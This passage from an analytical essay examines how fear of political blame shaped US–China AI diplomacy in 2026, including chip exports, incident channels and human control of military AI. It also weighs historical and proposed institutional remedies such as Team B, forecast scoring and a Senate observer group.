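Chip exports help to distinguish this explanation from the claim about blame. A president who feared looking soft would refuse both to sell chips to China and to slow American companies down. A president who listened mainly to industry would sell the chips and avoid regulation, which is closer to what Trump did. Biden's policy is harder to explain this way, because he imposed export controls over Nvidia's objections. But he too had support from organised groups. Transformer points to Schmidt, to think tanks that received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, and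 to Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation it criticises here, which now has a new name, is its own main funder.

Lobbying and fear of blame can also reinforce each other. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to a proposal is enough to get it done in Washington. Companies would have little reason to use the word if politicians did not mind looking soft on China. Lobbyists may therefore be exploiting an existing fear, and making it worse each time they warn that a bill would help Beijing.

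People who think the threat is real reply that a company can profit from a true warning. A lobbyist's motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, told the June hearing that policymakers should be "very worried" about advanced chips reaching China. He said the chips could strengthen China's military and help its companies compete with American ones. Transformer itself accepts that some who warn about China have legitimate concerns.

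The smuggling gives Feith's side some support. It suggests that Chinese buyers want the chips badly enough to break American law, and that American controls have leaked for years. It is weaker evidence that China would cheat on an AI agreement, because Beijing never agreed to the export controls. But it also bears on whether the United States would detect cheating. The US government began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and at the end of 2026 it still had not publicly established how many chips had reached China.

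## The United States–China talks on AI in 2026

Trump's administration opened the first official US–China talks on AI risks in two years while it was letting Nvidia sell chips to China. The previous round, in May 2024, led to that November's pledge on nuclear weapons, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on AI safety in China. By late November 2026, Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue, an incident channel and a spoken understanding about military AI, but not on limits to the models either country could build.

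The talks made American politicians take public positions on cooperating with China over AI, so their words and choices offer some evidence about the blame they expected.

### The attacks on Bernie Sanders

On April 29, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, held a panel at the Capitol on whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. Two of the speakers were Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs a government-backed committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026).

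Criticism began before the panel took place. In a post, Treasury Secretary Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" (Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*). He compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late socialist president, for economic advice (Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*). Dave McCormick, a Republican senator, called Sanders's approach "crazy" because of China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft (Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*). Townhall accused Sanders in a headline of waving "the Flag of AI Surrender" (*Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington*, 2026).

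Fox News (2026) reported more specific reasons from some critics. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, pointed out that China had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus and stopped its founders from leaving the country. He thought it foolish to offer China "a seat at the table" on American AI while it was shutting American companies out of its own. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute said he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but opposed discussing them with the Chinese Communist Party.

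Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down too (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)).

The attacks fit the claim that advocates of cooperation risk looking naive, but Sanders's opponents also had other reasons to criticise him. In March he had proposed a ban on new data centres until Congress passed broader rules. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called that ban "idiocy" and warned that it would help China. Many critics were therefore attacking a plan to slow down only the United States, not an agreement that would bind both countries. Harrigan's and Sobolik's objections are better evidence for the claim, because they were about the Chinese guests, in a conversation where nobody had offered China anything. But attacks from Congress and think tanks do not show how voters reacted, or that Sanders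 lost any support.

### Bessent's own talks with China

About a week after Bessent's post, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, which Bessent would lead, as Transformer noted. On May 14, during Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead, and that this lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

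Bessent could defend both positions. He had objected to letting foreigners influence American rules, and a protocol against terrorists need not give them any such influence. His emphasis on America's lead also made the talks somewhat easier to justify politically, since it presented China as the side that needed them. He may have intended this effect or simply said what he believed.

Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks, and their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue because he saw AI as a threat to both countries. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to one but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably lead to intellectual property theft. Bernie Sanders welcomed the talks but wanted them to work towards a treaty banning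 AI smarter than any human (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

Bessent said in May that the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started about four months later. On September 20, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*).

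### Trump's refusal and the senators' letter

By then, some of the strongest calls for restraint were coming from AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September, though he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down too. Trump was unmoved and told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

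On September 22, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council for shared international rules. Amodei suggested starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's promises (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

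Also on September 23, 17 Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen sent Trump a letter about his meeting with Xi, due the following day. They asked him to seek a formal agreement on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI, and to consider a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that the senators compared negotiating with China to nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union, which had produced agreements that each country could check. They admitted they did not know how consistently China applied its own AI rules, and said Congress should not wait for a deal before strengthening safeguards at home.

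The senators tried to make cooperation sound tough-minded. They wanted "technological verification of any agreed upon terms" and said international cooperation would protect American leadership in AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

Trump did not answer the letter, but he addressed the general question in a post on the morning of the summit. He wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

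The summit produced more than Trump's post suggested. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. They also created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

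### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. After returning to Washington, Bessent said they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he called this one of the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he described it accurately, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons.

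The agreement is also much vaguer. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that it appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switches on a system that then chooses its own targets. A government could satisfy the second meaning while violating the first, and the other government would have no text to cite.

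### Whether fear of blame shaped the talks

Roytburg observes that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy. Fear of blame could explain the difference. A president who worried about looking naive might denounce limits in front of voters and leave the negotiating to a cabinet secretary. He might also prefer the kinds of cooperation that Trump chose, because he could stop using an incident channel, cancel a dialogue or deny an unwritten understanding within a day. If China abused one of them, his opponents would have no signed treaty to hold against him.

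But Bessent discussed the talks publicly, on television and with reporters, and in May he listed the planned AI protocols among the summit's three most important achievements. Officials who feared blame for talking to China would be unlikely to boast about it. Trump's positions are also consistent with each other, since he objected to slowing AI down and an incident channel would not do that.

Small steps make sense even for a president who does not fear voters. Suppose that wrongly trusting China to use the channel honestly would do 2 units of harm, because American officials might believe a false message, and that lacking a channel China would have used honestly would do 8, because an accident might look like an attack. With these invented figures, the channel is worth setting up if the chance that China will use it honestly is above 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent. A president who thought China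 only 30 percent likely to be honest should therefore set it up, but could reasonably refuse a pause in training, where a betrayal might do far more damage.

Trump's refusal to consider a pause is a better test of the blame claim than his acceptance of a channel. He said he refused because slowing down would help China catch up. He may have said this because he believed it or because he feared the political consequences of a pause, and his public statements can't show which.

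Trump also probably had no deal to refuse. In mid-September, China's Foreign Ministry objected to American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it was therefore had some basis. If Beijing would have rejected a pause anyway, his refusal did not cause a needless race, whatever his motive.

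Lobbying explains this refusal less well than it explains the chip sales. The heads of two leading AI companies were asking for shared rules, and Trump turned them down. The industry was divided, though, and other companies may have preferred his position.

The senators' letter is evidence against a strong version of the blame claim. Seventeen politicians publicly asked for a deal with China, and even for a mutual pause, six weeks before the midterm elections. If they had expected voters to punish them severely, they could have waited until after the elections or approached the White House privately.

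The letter's signers may have had less to fear than most politicians. Five of the best-known signers, Van Hollen, Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth and Ben Ray Luján, all represent states that Trump lost in 2024, and only Luján's seat was up for election in November. Many Democratic voters also think AI is developing too fast, so the letter may have been popular with the people these senators most needed to please.

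An advertisement attacking Luján or another candidate for supporting an AI deal would show that opponents thought the attack would help them politically. A lack of such advertisements would be weaker evidence that they thought it wouldn't, because campaigns have many issues to choose from. Neither would show how voters treat a leader after China breaks an agreement, because the senators had only asked for one.

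Some advocates also tried to look tough on China in other ways. On the day of the letter, Warren and Kim joined Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, at a news conference demanding tighter chip controls. "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," Schumer said (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). Warren's two positions are consistent, but holding both also makes it harder for an opponent to call her soft on China.

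### Hawk's advantage or party loyalty

Trump received much less criticism for talking to China about AI than Sanders did, although only Trump could make commitments for the country. The hawk's advantage is one possible reason. Trump had spent years attacking China over trade, so people might assume that he would talk to Beijing only if it served American interests.

Party loyalty is a simpler explanation for the Republicans. Most of Sanders's critics were Republicans or members of the administration and had little reason to attack their own president. Steve Daines, a Republican senator, praised the September summit for bringing stability and said it was important for the two leaders to work together constructively. He also warned that the United States must not take China's progress in AI lightly, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

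Democrats were quiet about the AI talks, most likely because many of them wanted the talks and wanted Trump to go further. Party loyalty cannot explain this, because they were eager to call him soft on other subjects. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, accused him of "giving away the store to China" on trade, and Schumer said that no earlier president had negotiated away export controls. The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technologies flow overseas while the same Democrats did nothing. If Trump's reputation as a hawk had protected him from charges of weakness over the AI talks, it should have softened these attacks too.

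The content of the talks may also matter. Sanders wanted to halt data centres and eventually ban superintelligence, while Bessent was offering a way to report accidents. Sanders's policies might have drawn much the same attacks, and Bessent's few, whether a hawk or a dove had proposed them.

Sanders and Trump differ in party, reputation, office and policy, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. The Arctic experiment was able to separate reputation from party, but its respondents were ordinary Americans, whereas the reactions to the 2026 talks came mostly from politicians. A similar survey could tell every respondent that a president had agreed to the same incident channel, and vary only the president's party and whether the president was a hawk or a dove.

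### How China described the same meetings

Chinese officials usually gave fewer details than their American counterparts. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting in this table comes from Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" and an agreement to hold a dialogue |
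| **New York, September 20** | A proposal for a notification mechanism | Discussion of issues "relating to AI", later called the first AI dialogue |
| **Washington, September 24** | No new limits, then an incident channel and a dialogue | AI should stay under human control, then confirmation of the channel |
| **Shenzhen, November** | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI "always under human control" |

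Beijing was also slower to commit. Bessent announced the planned protocol on May 14, and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on May 19 (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)). When the White House announced the incident channel in September, Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), but both governments confirmed the channel the next day.

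Xi's general language about human control let China look responsible beside a president who was rejecting guardrails, and it echoed what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. It also suited China's effort to win support in the developing world, where China had launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries in July. Xi risked little by promising human control, because the promise did not require China to train smaller models or admit inspectors.

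Chinese experts, like American politicians, were wary of weakness, but to them it meant accepting terms set by the United States. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks designed by the United States alone. She wanted the two countries to share incident information and testing methods as equals. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as joint exercises and a channel for reporting incidents. Their views are not official policy, but they help shape the debate in China.

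If Chinese leaders share Cai's concern, Xi would want to avoid appearing to take orders from Washington. That could explain why official accounts described an exchange between equals and left out the American proposals. It could also make some agreements, such as one that relied on American tests to decide which Chinese models were safe, harder for him to accept even if he trusted the United States to comply.

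The vague accounts could also have more ordinary explanations that don't involve Xi fearing blame at home. Beijing may not have decided what it wanted, or may have been holding back concessions while it pressed for looser chip controls, one of Xi's main requests in September. It might also oppose a slowdown because China is behind and a pause could preserve America's lead. Comparing what state media told Chinese readers with what diplomats told foreigners might help distinguish these motives from fear of blame, since a leader worried about his own public would have most reason to leave American proposals out of the domestic version.

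## Institutions that could offset a one-sided error

Trump could have refused to discuss a pause because of his judgment of China or because he feared blame, and each cause would need a different remedy. Better advice can correct a mistaken judgment, but a president who judges China accurately and refuses out of fear needs protection from blame. A badly designed remedy can make matters worse, as an American experiment with outside analysts seems to have done in 1976.

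### Team B

In the mid-1970s, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, thought the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. Its chairman proposed a competing analysis to President Ford in 1975. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), board members helped choose three outside teams, together called Team B, to examine the data the agencies' analysts had used. Two teams studied technical questions, and the third studied Soviet objectives.

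Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on objectives. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), he hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report in 1957. The team concluded that the Soviet Union meant to overtake the United States in nuclear arms and was building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. The team believed the agencies had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did.

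The Senate committee considered outside review legitimate and found the technical teams useful. But it said the choice of members for the team on objectives had "predetermined" the result, because they all held similar views. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous experts. One-sided accounts of the secret exercise then leaked to the press.

Some of the team's forecasts turned out to be wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. Although it found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. In 1983 the CIA concluded that growth in Soviet military spending had slowed from about 1976, the year of the exercise. The team's main claim was about Soviet intentions, and it is harder to check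 because scholars who have used the archives still disagree about them. The board's complaint was reasonable, though, because the estimates of the 1960s had been too low.

A one-sided review can create a bias even when all its corrections are right. Suppose a rival has 100 missiles, and half of all estimates are 80 and half are 120, so the average is correct. If a board orders a review only when an estimate looks too low, and the reviewers correct every 80 to 100, the average rises to 110.

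Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members. He wrote that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been too low, so it made sense to pick people who disagreed with them, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the missile gap. This is a fair argument for a single review after a run of errors in one direction, but a poor one for a permanent panel of hawks or doves, because the agencies had overestimated Soviet missiles around 1960 and underestimated them a few years later. Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of its report and argued that some of the failings it identified persist in American assessments of adversaries.

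### Devil's advocates and multiple advocacy

The psychologist Irving Janis wanted more disagreement among a leader's own advisers. In his 1972 book *Victims of Groupthink*, he blamed several American foreign policy disasters on close-knit groups whose members had stopped criticising each other. He recommended, among other things, appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the plan the group favoured. The same year, the political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy, in which officials who really disagree argue their cases before the president. He thought it would work only if the officials had roughly equal information, staff and influence, and if someone neutral managed the debate.

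If a president leaned towards rejecting a Chinese offer, a devil's advocate would have to argue for accepting it, even if the advocate personally opposed it. Under multiple advocacy, the president would hear from someone who wanted to accept. Sincerity seems to matter, since Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments published in 2001 that a real dissenter prompted more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate.

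A leader who has already made up his mind can also include a critic to give the appearance of debate. Jost and colleagues describe such a critic as a "domesticated dissenter". Leaders may also exclude unwelcome critics entirely. President Johnson kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions of Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

Both methods are meant to improve judgment. Discussion alone did not reduce hawkish biases in the group experiments, but presidents' decisions during the Cold War did vary with the mix of advisers, so multiple advocacy has a better chance of working than holding more meetings. Neither reduces blame, and both might increase it. If an adviser had warned that China would cheat on an agreement, and it did, opponents could accuse the president of ignoring the warning. A president who rejected an agreement against an adviser's advice would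 seldom face a similar accusation, because nobody would know whether China would have complied.

### Why leaders weaken their own bureaucracies

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Jost argues that many leaders choose to have worse advice because knowledgeable officials can harm a leader as well as help one. By his count, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they have started since the Second World War. He attributes many of these failures to the rules that govern how diplomats, soldiers and spies pass information to the leader.

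Jost calls institutions integrated when officials can reach the leader and agencies can check each other's claims. India moved towards this model when it set up its National Security Council in the late 1990s. In siloed institutions, as in Pakistan at that time, agencies report to the leader but share little with each other, so mistakes go unchallenged. In fragmented institutions, the leader shuts officials out, so they have little reason to gather information. When India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, sent troops to build outposts on disputed land near China in 1961, his defence advisers feared that India could not hold them. Jost thinks the institutions of the time kept those fears from influencing Nehru.

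Jost compared institutions in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and found that states with integrated institutions more often achieved their goals in crises, according to *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro's (2025) review of his book. But well-informed officials can oppose the leader in public or, in some countries, stage a coup. Leaders who distrust their officials therefore tend to avoid integrated institutions, even when the advice would be useful.

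That choice also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since leaders who feel secure at home may handle crises better for other reasons. Mastro adds that officials often lack good information themselves, and that a leader can misread accurate reports. Jost's findings are also hard to apply to AI agreements because he studied crises that states started, so a government that wrongly turned down a good offer and avoided a crisis would not count as having miscalculated. His results suggest that integrated institutions prevent some reckless confrontations, but they are not evidence that such institutions prevent needless races.

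American reforms would also address only one side of the competition. Jost finds that China kept siloed and fragmented institutions after Mao because its leaders distrusted the bureaucracy. He links those institutions to misjudgments in the 2001 crisis, which began when a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided.

### Judging officials by their reasoning or their results

A president who signs an agreement that is likely to succeed will probably get the same blame if it fails as one who signed carelessly. Process accountability would distinguish between them by judging people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out.

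Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that having to justify a judgment can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it stronger. People are most self-critical when they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and about how they reached their conclusions, and whose views they do not know. Voters are a poor audience by this standard, because a president can read their views in polls and most of them will see only how an agreement turned out. An expert panel could meet the standard better if the president did not know which answer its members wanted.

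Process accountability has weaknesses too. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers warn that it can turn into a ritual in which officials follow the rules on paper and approve each other's work. They also describe the defence "I made the right mistake", in which an official who overestimated an enemy argues that underestimating it would have been much worse. Officials can use this defence after every false alarm, whether or not it is true.

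Scoring officials' forecasts makes that defence harder to abuse, because it separates the accuracy of their probabilities from the question of whether caution was wise. The usual measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. An analyst who gave China a 70 percent chance of keeping a promise would score 0.18 if it did and 0.98 if it did not. Someone who always answered 50 percent would score 0.5.

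*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both. The questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The average forecasts of people judged on accuracy scored 0.28, compared with 0.33 for those judged on reasoning and 0.30 for those judged on both (lower is better). But people judged on reasoning wrote explanations that did more to help others forecast well, so an agency might want to reward both accuracy and reasoning.

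Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected over 60,000 judgments from 1,894 national security officials, most of them at military colleges. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only 58 percent of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. These were quick survey answers, and formal intelligence work may be different. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that found the analysts were underconfident.

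The officials were also prone to false positives, meaning they were too ready to believe a statement was true. This need not favour hawks, because officials might overestimate the chance that China will cheat when asked about cheating, and the chance that it will comply when asked about compliance. An agency could put each question to a different group. If the two average answers added up to much more than 100 percent, the agency would know that the wording was affecting the estimate.

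Better forecasts improve leaders' judgment but do little to protect them from blame, since voters may not care that the president relied on a forecaster with a good record. Forecasters fear blame too, and American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted systematically scoring their analysts' forecasts because doing so could expose the analysts to excessive criticism.

Intelligence agencies that don't score their forecasts for accuracy tend to react to the latest scandal. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics faulted American agencies for missing the plot behind the September 11 attacks, and then for reporting weapons of mass destruction in Iraq that did not exist. An agency that responds by becoming quicker or slower to raise an alarm exchanges missed threats for false alarms, or the reverse.

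### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Accurate forecasts are of little use if nobody proposes an agreement. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to advise the president, prepare for negotiations and study verification. Its staff had a professional reason to look for agreements, while other agencies in these debates had forces, weapons or alliances to protect. In the mid-1960s it pressed for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, while many State Department officials gave priority to a shared NATO nuclear force, which Moscow opposed. The United States abandoned the force and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Several allies had also disliked the NATO plan, so the agency does not deserve all the credit.

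The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was meant to affect presidents' judgment by making sure that someone argued for restraint. It gave them little political cover, because hawks expected it to support agreements and could discount its advice. Presidents could also easily weaken it. After the first SALT agreements, which Senator Henry Jackson thought too generous to Moscow, the Nixon administration cut the agency's budget and replaced many of its senior officials. President Reagan's first choice to run it, Eugene Rostow, had campaigned against SALT II. The State Department absorbed the agency in 1999. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a Congressional Research Service report, a lack of confidence in arms control extended to the State Department under George W. Bush.

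An AI agency with the same mandate would probably have the same trouble. It would be most useful under a president who was too suspicious of China, but that president would also have the most reason to weaken it.

### Sharing blame in the Senate

The Senate Arms Control Observer Group came closer to addressing blame. Bob Dole and Robert Byrd, the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, created it in 1985 with Reagan's support. Before then, most senators had learned the details of a treaty only after negotiators had finished it, and three treaties from the 1970s remained unratified, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*. The group's 12 members could join American delegations, question negotiators in private and meet Soviet delegates informally.

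If the Soviets cheated, senators who had followed the talks and supported the result could not easily call the president a fool, because they would have been fooled too. The group also gave the Senate more of the informed specialists whose endorsements matter in Kreps and colleagues' model. In the running example, a president who thinks China is 70 percent likely to comply would sign if sharing the blame for misplaced trust cut the president's portion in half.

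The Senate approved the START treaty of 1992 by 93 votes to 6, almost the same margin as for the INF Treaty. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that the group's influence is hard to demonstrate, since both parties already supported arms control. Its article says every original member voted for the INF Treaty, but it lists Malcolm Wallop as a member, and he was one of the five senators who voted against the treaty. Serving in the group evidently did not win over Wallop, a committed opponent who had also defended Team B.

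In 1999 the Senate gave the group a broader remit and renamed it the National Security Working Group. It did little until President Obama's officials began briefing it on New START in 2009. Jon Kyl, the leading Republican in the talks over ratification, used its meetings to look for weaknesses in the treaty and attack them in front of colleagues. Only four of the 13 Republicans who supported New START belonged to the group. Carl Levin, a senior Democrat, still thought the early briefings had prevented problems later. The original group had more success partly because its members wanted it to succeed, so such a group may be able to build on goodwill between the parties but not create it.

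### Two designs for AI

Two of these remedies could be adapted to AI. The designs that follow are hypothetical, though both have precedents.

One option is a standing review that would record the expected harm of both misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion before a president answered an offer from China. Intelligence analysts would estimate the chance that China would comply, a second group would estimate the harm of misplaced trust, and a third the harm of misplaced suspicion. Separating the groups would make it harder for the analysts to lower their estimate because a betrayal would be terrible, which would count the harm of betrayal twice.

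The review would then calculate the trust threshold, preferably as a range. If misplaced suspicion would do 40 units of harm and misplaced trust between 50 and 80, the threshold would lie between 56 and 67 percent. If the analysts thought China 70 percent likely to comply, signing would look better across the whole range. The president could still refuse, but would have to explain why in writing, as would a president who signed when the chance was below the range. A decision to keep racing when there was no offer would go through the review once a year, so that it did not escape scrutiny just because nothing had changed.

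After a fixed number of years, a panel would open the record, which could affect both leaders' judgment and the blame they receive. A president who had signed an agreement when the odds were good and been betrayed could use the record to show that the decision was careful. One who had refused when the odds were good would have to expect questions about that decision, as a president who signs already does.

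Congress tried something similar for weapons. In 1975 it began requiring the government to submit statements on how major new weapons would affect arms control, but the early statements contained so little that members complained. Officials could just as easily choose numbers for an AI review to suit a decision the president had already made. Scoring the analysts on the accuracy of their estimates would help, but if the president refused an offer, nobody could score the estimate of whether China would have honored it. The agency would have to score the same analysts on smaller questions, such as whether China would answer a test message on the incident channel within a day.

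The other design is a bipartisan group of senators that would follow talks with China on AI from the start. The Senate could use its existing National Security Working Group, to which it was still making appointments in March 2025, according to the Congressional Record's *Arms Control*. The group would need members from both parties who wanted tighter chip controls, as well as some who wanted a pause. It would hear about offers the president rejected as well as those he accepted, so at least a few politicians outside the administration would know about a possible missed opportunity.

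This would have given Trump more political cover than the senators' letter of September 2026, which only Democrats signed and which came only a day before he met Xi. But Trump's agreements with China on AI did not need Senate approval, and a president who can act alone has less reason to share information with possible critics. The group would probably get full access only if the president wanted a formal treaty or expected to need help defending a deal.

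Some recent proposals include parts of these designs. Friedman wants national security agencies to collect data on their officials' errors of judgment. In May 2026, CSIS proposed that both governments test any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before they use it, including for a bias towards escalation. But if the tests measured only that bias, a model whose advice was too trusting of rivals could pass. By contrast, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review approvals of chip sales but not refusals, which would guard against misplaced trust without addressing misplaced suspicion.

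### Control, secrecy and overcorrection

Congress could give reviewers fixed terms and let both parties choose them. That would make it harder to repeat what the advisory board did with Team B, but Congress could not make a president listen to the reviewers. Mastro thinks Trump seems to fit Jost's account of leaders who shut out a bureaucracy they see as a threat. A president who disliked the standing review could also keep offers unwritten, as Trump and Xi did with their understanding on military AI.

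Secrecy limits how much any of these bodies can do about blame. If the evidence is classified, voters must trust the reviewers, and officials who leak will choose the parts that help their side. But if everything were published, Beijing might learn that Washington would sign at 60 percent, and would then know how little reassurance it had to offer.

Remedies could also overcorrect and make a leader too trusting. In the running example, this happens once the president's expected blame for a betrayal falls below 15 units. Suppose inspections, a bipartisan group and a standing review each halved the blame. Together they would cut it from 90 units to about 11. The president's threshold would then be 59 percent, just below the country's threshold of 60 percent, and a fourth remedy would lower the president's further.

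Hawks would object that even the first remedy could do harm. If misplaced trust would do 95 units of harm and misplaced suspicion only 5, the president's threshold of 92.5 percent is already slightly too trusting, and halving the blame would lower it to about 90 percent. Whether a president needs more political cover therefore depends on the stakes, so the review should estimate them before anyone tries to reduce the blame.

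### A test that counts both errors

A fair test of a remedy would count needless refusals as well as betrayals. History is poorly suited to this test because nobody knows whether rivals would have honored the offers that governments refused. In a simulation, designers can decide in advance whether the rival will comply, then give officials the kind of mixed evidence they would have in practice.

Imagine 200 simulated offers, half of them sincere. As before, misplaced trust does 60 units of harm and misplaced suspicion 40. These are possible results for officials working without a remedy and with each of two different ones:

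| Officials | Sincere offers refused | False offers accepted | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 50 | 10 | 2,600 |
| **A remedy that makes them more trusting** | 20 | 33 | 2,780 |
| **A remedy that makes them more accurate** | 30 | 10 | 1,800 |

A test that counted only needless refusals would favour the remedy that makes officials more trusting. That remedy does more harm than no remedy, and it doesn't help officials tell sincere offers from false ones. The other remedy prevents 20 needless refusals without allowing any more betrayals.

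The result also depends on what share of the offers are sincere. If nearly all were, almost any remedy that made officials more trusting would look good, so the designers should repeat the test with different shares of sincere offers. Tetlock and Mellers recommend "adversarial collaboration", in which people with opposing views agree beforehand on a test that could change their minds. Here, hawks and doves would have to agree on the evidence, the shares to test and how harmful each kind of error is before seeing any results.

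A remedy for blame needs a different test, which could build on the survey experiment about a Chinese offer described earlier. Researchers could tell some respondents that a bipartisan group had endorsed the president's choice, whether that was to sign or to refuse. The endorsement might soften voters' reaction to both a needless race and a betrayal, so researchers should check whether it brings the ratio of blame for the two errors closer to the ratio of their harms. If it made voters forgive any betrayal, presidents would have too little reason to be careful about whom they trusted.
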